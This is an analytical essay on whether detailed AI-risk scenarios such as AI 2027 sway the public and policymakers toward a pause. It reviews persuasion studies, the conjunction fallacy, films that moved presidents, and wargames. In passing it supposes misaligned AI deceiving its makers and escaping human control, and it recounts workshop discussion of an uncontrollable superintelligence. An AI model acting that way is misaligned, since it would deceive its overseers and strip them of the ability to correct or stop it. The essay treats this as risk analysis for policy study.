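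*Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by Noah Wilson, found more favorable results for stories. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of why an AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a hypothetical story in which people gradually lose control. He then asked whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation of AI, on a scale from -1 (less) to 3 (much more).

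The story scored highest on both questions, averaging 1.88 for concern (against 1.24 to 1.52 for the other texts) and 2.04 for support for regulation (against 1.56 to 1.60). Twenty-four of its 25 readers said they had become more supportive of regulation. But the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179 for concern and 0.400 for regulation), so the story could easily have come first by chance. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Everyone also read something alarming and then reported how their own views had changed, the same setting in which the music decoy did well. Wilson's claim to have definitively found that short texts can change people's views of AI risk is too strong.

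Wilson's result is at least consistent with some newer work on subjects other than AI. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI to write personalised scenarios about long-term policy problems, such as cuts to science funding. The problems came to feel closer to them, but their attitudes changed less reliably.

Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, whereas concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. The research firm Engagious gives similar advice in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups with American conservatives and liberals. It recommends a story that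 begins with problems people already have, such as lost jobs and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and ends with catastrophe. However, that story argued for guardrails, and people who support guardrails because they worry about their children may still see no reason to stop building more capable AI.

### The surveys that asked about a pause

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, showed each of its American participants one of several news items about AI. It asked participants before and after whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The share answering "yes" rose from 24 to 39 percent on average, according to the group's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*. The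 share answering "yes" when asked whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly rose from 22 to 35 percent, or from 56 to 69 percent counting "maybe" as well.

These are big changes for a few minutes' reading or viewing, and they concern a real policy. The government question even describes a unilateral pause, since it doesn't mention other countries. But that omission makes the answers less useful for predicting officials' views, because officials would think of China without being prompted.

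But this was another before-and-after survey with no control group, and only about 50 people saw each item, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point rise is a real effect.

The most effective items were a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus. After watching one of them, 54 percent said the laboratories should pause. In both interviews, a professor explained why AI needed a pause, so viewers heard an authority recommend the policy as well as describe the danger. AI 2027 contains no such recommendation. If viewers in 2023 were persuaded mainly by the recommendation, AI 2027 would raise support for a pause by less than the interviews did, however frightening its ending.

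Estimated risk and support for a pause also did not always rise together. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports that every item raised people's average estimate of the chance of extinction, including both items from Fox News. Yet in one Fox News group, the share who wanted the laboratories to pause fell. The largest rise in estimated risk, 11 points, followed a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky (Soares's co-author), but support for a pause was highest after the two interviews. With 50 people per item, these differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with being frightened and wanting a pause being separate steps.

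More Americans now think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In April 2023, about 12 percent of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named it, without prompting, among the three most likely causes. The Observatory's later *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports twice that share. If people new to the topic are the easiest to persuade, as the Harvard results suggest, the same news items would probably have less effect today.

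The starting level of support also depends heavily on the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent of 1,509 American adults polled in summer 2025 favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 percent opposed it. In the Observatory's survey, support started at 24 percent. Two years of news separate the surveys, and the Observatory also offered "maybe" as an answer, while Verasight told people that some experts had proposed the pause. The 43-point gap is nearly three times the change that the news items produced. An experimenter who used Verasight's wording would find most people already in favour and might conclude that scenarios have no effect.

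### How many officials would a test need?

Suppose that half of all officials support a verified joint pause, and that reading AI 2027 would raise this to 56 percent. Six points could decide a close vote in a committee, so it would be worth knowing about. The number of officials that a survey experiment would need in each group, readers and non-readers, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

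where p is the starting level of support and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so that a text with no effect would look effective only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so that a real effect of size d would show up four times in five. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.06, the top line comes to 3.92 and the bottom to 0.0036, which gives about 1,100 officials per group. The total of 2,200 is roughly four times the membership of Congress.

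Researchers who study elites usually get far fewer participants. Field emailed 1,090 experts, almost exactly the number that one group would need, and 111 took part. If 111 officials took part in the test of AI 2027, each group would have about 55 people, and the same formula gives a d of about 27 points. Support would have to rise from 50 to 77 percent for the researchers to reliably detect the change. A true rise of 6 points, or even 15, would probably not be statistically significant, and the result would be reported as evidence that AI 2027 does not sway policymakers.

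The formula also assumes that everyone assigned to read the scenario reads it. If only half do and the rest are unaffected, a 6-point effect on readers shrinks to 3 points across the group. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the number needed, to about 4,400 per group. The Harvard audience sat through an hour on AI risk, but they had chosen to come. A busy official who receives a long web page from a stranger is likely to skim it.

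Researchers could detect smaller effects with few people by asking officials about a pause both before and after the reading, while keeping the control group. If the earlier answers predict the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8, say), adjusting for them removes much of the noise, and a study of 111 officials could detect an effect of about 16 points instead of 27. Researchers could also study state legislators, as Schiff and Schiff did. If a tenth of the 7,300 offices replied, about the rate Field got with experts, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 10 points. A sample that size could detect changes like those the Observatory reported, if they are real, though state legislators would not negotiate a pause with China.

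The political scientist Adam Zelizer got more data from a small group of politicians by giving each one several treatments. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare some 300 cases in which a legislator had heard a briefing with 900 in which the legislator had not. The same design would suit short briefings on separate AI measures, such as inspections of data centres or security rules for AI companies. It would suit AI 2027 less well, because the scenario bears on all of those measures, and an official who has read it will remember it when asked about each one.

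## Why do detailed stories persuade, and do officials respond as the public does?

Most experiments with AI texts have been too small to show whether stories persuade better than arguments, but research on other subjects helps explain why they might. Added detail often makes a prediction seem more probable, even to professional forecasters, although each detail is one more thing that has to come true. However, experiments on climate change and public health suggest that a story can move people without winning their support for a policy. In one trial, local officials found a story a weaker reason to act than a conventional briefing.

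### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction, the claim that two things are both true, can never be more probable than either of them alone. For example, rain and thunder tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain, because it can rain without thunder.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

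The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answers correct. So Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which removes the reason to read it that way. Eighty-two percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Training in statistics reduced the error, which only 36 percent of graduate students with several statistics courses made. But knowing the subject did not help when 103 doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have. In an average of 91 percent of direct comparisons, they ranked an unlikely symptom paired with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Long experience with China may therefore do little to protect an official from the same mistake about a story involving China.

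Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, and feminism fits her much better than banking does. When they left out the sketch and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

A plausible cause, like a good fit, can make a more detailed story seem likelier. In another test, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee. The other group's list added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", and that group ranked the killing as likelier, even though the added motive excludes killings for any other reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself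 and is not the first thing that comes to mind.

AI 2027 contains many causes like this. An official might doubt that an AI will lie to its makers, but find it easier to believe that it will lie to them about research that could expose it, even though this narrower claim cannot be more probable.

### The test on forecasters

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 percent, even though the second scenario includes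 the first. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people given a cause and an effect tend to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. For example, a break in relations is quite likely if Russia invades Poland. That likelihood then raises their estimate of both events happening, though they should have lowered it to allow for the chance that Russia doesn't invade.

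The forecasters' mistake is less clear-cut than the students' mistake about Linda, because no forecaster saw both versions. For this reason, Tversky and Kahneman call it a conjunction "error" and reserve "fallacy" for people who compare the two directly. The averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. The group that saw only the ending may have guessed too low, since a forecaster who had not thought of Poland would be right to raise her estimate of a diplomatic break once somebody mentioned it.

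A scenario can therefore both inform and mislead a reader. An official may learn from AI 2027 that AI could speed up AI research, and sensibly become more worried. She may also overestimate the chance that China will steal a particular model in early 2027.

Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued many such errors disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. On this view, an official should ask in how many of 100 possible futures China steals the model, and in how many of those the AI then escapes human control. Asking for percentages is not enough to prevent the error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all.

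### What is easy to imagine

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "-ing", and they averaged 6.4. Students asked for seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place averaged 2.9, although all seven-letter "-ing" words fit that description. Other students estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain. The median estimates were 13.4 for the "-ing" words and 4.7 for the larger group that includes them.

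Detail can persuade a scenario's writers as well as its readers. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post by the team behind AI 2027, warns that an author who has written a scenario in great detail may overestimate its likelihood, because it is now easier to imagine than the unwritten alternatives. Psychologists use the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely something is by how easily it can be imagined. The post also names fixating on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of the method.

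Planners have a similar problem. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) notes that planners who work from a single scenario are more prone to anchoring, in which a person's first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all later ones. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, gives officials five futures to test policies against. GO-Science built them by combining six uncertainties in different ways, and expects the real future to contain elements of each.

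AI 2027 has two endings, but its readers follow a single path until the company decides whether to race. The single path probably makes the scenario more memorable than five contrasting futures, but also a worse guide to how varied the future could be.

### Five likely steps

Some arithmetic shows how far a convincing story can mislead. Suppose a scenario has five steps:

1. AI companies automate coding.
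2. The automated coders greatly speed up AI research.
3. The systems that result are misaligned.
4. The company puts them to work throughout the economy anyway.
5. People can no longer correct or stop them.

Suppose also that each step has a 70 percent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. (These figures are invented.) The chance of the whole path is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

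or 17 percent. An official who nods at every step may feel that the story as a whole is about 70 percent likely, and she would be out by a factor of four.

But the 17 percent covers only this path to losing control of AI, and there may be others. The company might never automate coding and still use another method to build something it cannot control. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent when this path fails at some step, the total chance is about 21 percent. If it is 20 percent, the total is about 33 percent. An official deciding whether to support a pause needs the total, which includes paths the scenario doesn't cover.

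Critics can misuse the multiplication too. Someone could split the same story into ten steps, still give each one 70 percent, and conclude that the risk is only 3 percent. The smaller steps should each be likelier, at about 84 percent, which brings the total back to 17 percent. Each probability should also be estimated as if the earlier steps have happened. A reader who judges steps two to five in isolation might give each of them 50 percent and get 4 percent for the whole story, because she has ignored how much each step makes the next more likely.

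Adding a date to a story makes it less likely to come true. If half of that 17 percent falls before 2031, a story that ends in 2030 has a chance of about 8 percent. An official who hears that the date has slipped learns something about the 8 percent figure but perhaps rather little about the 17 percent.

Stories about a successful pause and the race argument are open to the same error. In Vance's reply to Douthat, America pauses, China does not, and Americans end up enslaved to Chinese AI. This short scenario leaves out several steps, including one in which China keeps control of its own superintelligence. It may be a good argument, but sounding natural does not make it probable. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people tend to favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such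 as a plan that fails.

### What writing a scenario can test

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

In its post on scenario scrutiny, the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project also challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The team argues that many proposals fail this test because writing a story means having to keep asking what happens next. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may turn out to express only approval of democracy. A plan to beat China to AGI may not specify what America would do with a year's lead, such as whether it would hack Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy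 the economic growth while China catches up.

The project's best example comes from drafting a later scenario about what the American government should do. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had built a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. Someone who only wrote that the two countries should pause could easily have missed this gap.

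In the AI Futures Project comments, a reader objected that it makes no sense to expect governments to follow their incentives when President Trump sets tariffs on a whim. One of the writers replied that considering incentives was only a sanity check. Needing a major power to act against its own interests counts against a plan, though the planner may have good reasons to expect it to. Another reader pointed out that scenarios rest on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to act. If nobody can legitimately order, verify or enforce a pause, more detail about what happens afterwards will not help.

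The project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client would be unwise to hire a builder who could not produce one, but a blueprint alone is not enough reason to hire him. Tversky and Kahneman found that detail makes a story seem likelier, so a writer can convince herself that a weak plan would work. Trying and failing to write the story is more informative, because she has failed even though the detail should have made the plan seem more plausible to her. But the failure may only mean that the story is missing something. The verification programme fixed one story about a pause, and other failed attempts might need a similar fix.

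### Letters from 2050

A scenario might win support for a policy by making readers care more about the people in it, even if it does not make the events seem more likely. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this with climate change in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They randomly assigned American parents to read one of three texts about 2050: a factual report, the same content as a letter from a stranger living then, or the same content as a letter from their own child, which an AI wrote using the child's name, age, gender and home. Each text described one future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not.

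Among the 1,654 parents in the main analysis, both kinds of letter raised empathic concern for people living in 2050 by a little over half a point. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, and hearing from one's own child worked no better than hearing from a stranger. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 and 0.05 points lower among readers of the letters than among readers of the report, and the margins of error are consistent with a rise of at most about 0.2.

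The result for donations is less conclusive. Participants could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and those who read the letters did so 3 or 4 percentage points more often. The true effect could be anywhere from a 2-point decrease to a 10-point increase.

The letters raised parents' empathy but did not change their support for the policies, even though parents who felt more empathy did support the policies more. Perhaps people who already favour climate action also feel more for future generations, or perhaps something else in the letters offset the effect of empathy. Powdthavee and colleagues found that the letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, which might explain such an offset. The letters had no clear effect on how likely the bad future seemed. This analysis was not planned in advance, so its results are tentative,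 but they fit poorly with the idea that anything vividly described seems more probable. If readers of AI 2027 reacted in the same way, it would also be bad news for advocates of a pause, since an official who thinks disaster is coming whatever anyone does has little reason to risk political capital on preventing it.

A weakness of the analysis is that it covers only parents who read both futures, about 68 percent of those who passed the quality checks. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned this restriction, but it left uneven groups, with 659 readers of the report, 515 of the stranger's letter and 480 of the child's. Since they assigned parents at random, more parents evidently gave up on the letters than on the report, and those who finished the letters may have been unusual. The dropout is also some evidence against Lifland's claim that more people finish a scenario than an abstract argument,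 although a machine wrote these letters, whereas a popular blogger rewrote AI 2027.

All three groups received much the same information, so the experiment shows that telling it as a personal story added little, but not that the information itself had no effect. Most American parents have heard about climate change for years and have a view on it, whereas an official may first encounter the idea of AI automating AI research in AI 2027. If the scenario persuades that official, it may be because of the forecast more than the storytelling.

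### Stories and numbers for officials

Public health researchers have run several experiments on what persuades state and local officials, and they had reasons to expect stories to be persuasive. Ross Brownson, who had surveyed state legislators about cancer policy, advised advocates to consider telling a compelling story through someone the legislator respects, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Legislators who prioritize fighting cancer more likely to base decisions on research* (2016).

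Experiments that Brownson worked on give that advice little support. In an earlier one, he and his colleagues gave legislators, their staff and executive officials in six states either a data-based or a story-based brief on breast cancer screening. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review, reports that the type of brief made little or no difference. On average, participants rated their likelihood of using the brief at 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5.

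A later trial found a difference, in favour of the conventional brief. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 331 elected local officials in the United States to read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. The first was a plainly written version of the usual expert summary. The second told the story of people in similar situations, one living in an area zoned only for single-family houses and the other in an area with both homes and shops. The third presented the risks with easily understood numbers and graphics, and the fourth combined the story with the numbers.

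The officials then said whether the brief gave local governments a strong reason to act:

| Brief | Agreed it gave a strong reason to act | Said it affected them emotionally | Likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summary | 58.5% | 25.6% | 42.7% |
| Risk numbers | 51.9% | 28.4% | 46.9% |
| Story | 31.7% | 38.8% | 36.6% |
| Story and risk numbers | 42.2% | 36.1% | 40.2% |

Only the differences in the first column are statistically significant. The story seems to have moved more officials emotionally but convinced fewer, much as the letters from 2050 did with parents, although the emotional difference could be due to chance. It also didn't hold their attention any better. Schiff and Schiff had found that stories drew slightly more clicks from legislators' offices than expert information did, so a story may make officials more likely to open a text without making the text more persuasive.

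Dodson and colleagues emphasise that the ratings were similar overall. With about 80 officials per brief and several ratings to compare, one striking result deserves some suspicion. Fewer than one in twenty of the officials they invited completed the survey. Still, the result makes sense, because two invented residents can show what a zoning rule feels like but not that it reduces obesity across a town. Officials who have to defend a decision in public may notice this difference more than ordinary readers do. Of the officials surveyed, 92 percent also said that local data were important in deciding what to work on.

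AI 2027 most resembles the combined brief, because it pairs a story with published forecasts. That brief did somewhat better than the story alone but worse than the usual summary. If officials respond to AI in the same way, a short statement of the forecast, with the story as an optional illustration, would persuade more of them than the story with the forecasts attached. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this when it recommends that writers give busy policymakers a clear, scannable list of the main ideas.

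Clearer numbers did not help in the zoning trial, and they would be harder to use in a scenario. An official can check a county's obesity rate, but the chance that AI research will be fully automated by a given year is a matter of judgment. Probabilities also do not fit easily into a story. The AI Futures Project admits that it is awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so its narrative follows one path and the uncertainty goes into footnotes and supplements, which an official who reads only the narrative will miss.

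The effect of evidence can also depend on an official's party. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Dodson and colleagues emailed state legislators figures on child maltreatment, sometimes with estimates of what maltreatment cost public services in their own state. They report that adding this economic evidence increased engagement only among Democrats. This does not show that Democrats would respond more to forecasts about AI, but an average across all officials could hide a large effect on some of them.

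These officials were all considering familiar problems that they had the power to address. A councillor can change a zoning rule quickly, without considering whether China will do the same. The officials who would decide on a pause work on national security, and they would be judging a technology that does not exist yet. The health experiments are a reason to doubt that stories have a special power over officials, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect of AI 2027 would be.

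### Changing beliefs without changing policy

Officials sometimes change their beliefs when they see good evidence. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, the economists Guglielmo Briscese and John List (2026) showed policymakers the results of a large field experiment on incentives to open college savings accounts, a common American policy. The incentives had not worked, and the policymakers, who had been too optimistic, adjusted their views. But they also became less keen on running further experiments.

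Briscese and List planned a second experiment to find out why officials who have just learned that a policy does not work would want fewer tests of policies. Some officials would see another disappointing result on its own, and others would see it with an explanation of why the study was reliable. If officials turn against experiments because they distrust the study, the explanation should reduce their opposition. If it does not, they may simply dislike unwelcome findings. Briscese and List also planned to ask officials whether they fear bad publicity, budget cuts or damage to their reputations.

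Officials who run savings programmes do very different work from White House officials, and a finished experiment is much firmer evidence than a forecast. Still, these programme officials accepted the facts and drew a conclusion the researchers might not have wanted. An official could likewise accept AI 2027's account of the risk but prefer not to investigate it further, especially if she expected to take the blame for what she found.

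Officials' practice can also change without a matching change in what they report. The systematic review of evidence summaries describes an experiment in which researchers sent targeted messages to public health departments. After 18 months, the messages had not significantly changed how much the departments said they had considered research in a recent decision, but the departments that received them had put more evidence-based policies on children's weight into practice.

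Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found a similar gap among 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to win their support for a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two studies, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but ranked last of eight at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The researchers compared only 15 sets of conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between changes in opinion and signing.

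They also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had. If a scenario works the same way, its most visible effect on Congress could be getting members who already want a pause to say so. This effect would not show up in a survey of their opinions, and it would look like persuasion in a count of their public statements. However, signing a petition has almost no consequences for the signer, while a member of Congress who calls for a pause has to answer to voters, donors and colleagues who will ask about China.

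## Have imagined catastrophes changed security policy before?

American presidents have several times watched a film or read a novel about a catastrophe and then questioned their staff about it. In the best-known cases, new defences followed more often than restraint. Officials have also acted out AI crises in exercises, where many favour working with China when the enemy is an AI. But the organisers have published little about what participants thought before and after the exercises.

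### *The Day After*

In October 1983, six weeks before its broadcast, Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war with the Soviet Union destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, Reagan called the film very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He couldn't say whether it would help the "anti nukes" (campaigners against nuclear weapons). His own reaction was that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war.

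Reagan agreed with campaigners for disarmament that there must never be a nuclear war. But he already believed that strong nuclear forces prevented one, so picturing war more vividly gave him another reason to want them. Similarly, an official who believes that America's lead in AI keeps the country safe could finish AI 2027 more frightened and more determined to keep that lead.

By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, the White House had planned its response to the film. Reagan wrote that he knew it was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that his side would take it over and say "it shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". George Shultz, the secretary of state, would appear on the same channel straight afterwards. About 100 million Americans watched the film, according to the notes published with Reagan's diary. Pollsters who surveyed people just before and after the broadcast found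 little change in their views on nuclear policy.

Gizmodo concludes that Reagan thought the film validated his tough policy towards the Soviets, but in the November entry he also looked for a way to reassure them. He thought they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that America ought to tell them, without going soft, that nobody intended to attack them. He and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Four years later Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles, and admirers of the film sometimes give the film some of the credit.

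Reagan's diary offers little evidence that the film led him to the treaty. He doesn't connect the film with his wish to reassure the Soviets. On the day he wrote of that wish, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on America's plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He had asked for that work in October 1981, two years before he saw the film. The treaty also needed a Soviet leader who would sign it, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until 1985. The film may well have deepened a dread that Reagan already felt, but he had other reasons to seek a treaty. In the weeks around the broadcast, he used the film to defend his existing policy.

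### Stories that came before new defences

Another film that Reagan saw in 1983 had a more traceable result. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether this could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on securing the government's computers and communications.

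Specialists had understood the danger for years. Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who later advised the film's writers, had written about it in 1967, 16 years before Reagan learned of it from the film. This is the best case for a story's influence on policy, because a president asked a specific question, got an answer from his own general and ordered action. It helped that nobody in Washington opposed securing computers, and that doing so did not depend on what the Soviet Union did.

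In 1998 Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist with an engineered virus. He asked experts whether it was plausible, and that year he sought more money for biodefence, including a stockpile of drugs and vaccines. But his administration had been working on the threat since 1995, when a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The novel probably made Clinton more impatient for progress on a programme he already supported.

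The influence of Dark Winter, an exercise held in June 2001, is harder to isolate. Former senior officials acted out a smallpox attack on the United States, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president, and found that they had far too little vaccine. The US government later ordered enough for every American, and in December 2002 George W. Bush announced that soldiers and some health workers would be vaccinated. But the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came a few months after the exercise and would explain these decisions without it. The government had also ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise.

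In the most recent case, Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain in 2023, and that October he signed an executive order on AI safety. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who saw the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden wasn't already worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden very likely was already worried, since the White House had obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies in July, the month the film came out. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government, but not to stop building the models.

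We can't estimate from these cases how often a story affects policy, because nobody has a list of the thrillers that presidents enjoyed but didn't act on. The cases are also weak precedents for a pause, because in each one the government bought protection or gave orders to people under its authority, and didn't need a rival to agree.

### Science fiction and killer robots

Political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that novels and films could influence foreign policy by giving people "synthetic experiences" that affect how they think about real events. The editor of the journal that published their article wrote a 2018 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money whose title, *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy*, presents the influence as established. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, however, Charli Carpenter notes that scholars often assert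 a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data.

Carpenter and Kevin Young tested part of the theory on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and they describe the results in Good Authority, a political science website. Their survey was about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using the *Terminator* films to scare people. Young and Carpenter tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made respondents more hostile to the weapons. They also asked everyone which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the respondents answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

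Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just been asked about the films. When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

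Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions but not who watched the films, and whatever draws people to stories about murderous machines may also make them dislike autonomous weapons. The effect of question order is harder to explain this way, but it appeared only among the keenest fans, and a researcher who looks at several groups will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance. The treatment was also very mild, since ticking *The Terminator* on a list only reminds someone of a story, whereas reading AI 2027 takes an afternoon.

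Taken at face value, the result suggests that AI 2027 would matter most to officials who already know the genre. But at the Harvard event on AI risk, the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Both could be true, because Soares gave his audience arguments that many of them had not heard, whereas a list of films can only remind people of what they have already seen.

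### An AI workshop in Ottawa

Unlike a film, an exercise requires officials to decide what they would do. On 26 March 2025, a week before AI 2027 appeared, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry, spent a day in Ottawa discussing AI and national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted the event with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report what the participants said about several possible versions of 2030, from one in which AI has barely improved to one in which nobody can control a superintelligence.

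Those who discussed the uncontrollable superintelligence came close to recommending a pause. They thought the greatest risks were human extinction, enslavement and a general loss of power. They considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and accepted that this would cause mass starvation. They said that preparing a response and researching control were worthwhile, but that avoiding the situation altogether through international agreements was most important. They wanted outside auditors and monitoring that would keep working "even in times of conflict". They acknowledged that competition between countries might keep development going regardless.

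Other participants considered a future in which only China has a superintelligence and can control it. Some called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. They wanted Canada and its allies to press China to stop using the system or to accept safe terms. Participants who discussed a superintelligence under American control did name benefits, but they feared that a rival might start a nuclear war to prevent it, or that its owner might pretend to destroy it and carry on in secret. A verified joint pause would also have to deal with this kind of deception.

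Discussions held on the same day in the same building treated China as a necessary partner in one case and the main danger in another. The scenario is the obvious explanation, since each discussion began from a different assumption about who or what was in control. But about 30 people were divided among several discussions, so one forceful speaker could also explain much of the difference.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop that a government office co-hosted lists the policy recommendations that participants raised. One was to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. This is a conditional global pause, and no other exercise described here has produced anything so close to what pause advocates want. The proposal can't be attributed to Canadian officials, however, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that the report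 does not necessarily reflect the views of all the participants or their organisations. They also did not limit its proposals to those that were politically feasible, and one participant told the closing session that "mutual disarmament will not happen". Canada would also have much less to give up in a pause than America or China.

The report summarises what people said during the day, but it doesn't compare surveys of their opinions from the morning and evening. The officials who wanted an international agreement may already have wanted one when they arrived.

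### RAND's crises

RAND has run far more of these exercises than anyone else described here. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of "Day After" simulations, named after an older RAND method. Typically, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and play the senior members of the National Security Council. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

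*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario similar to the race argument. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Participants often proposed investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster.

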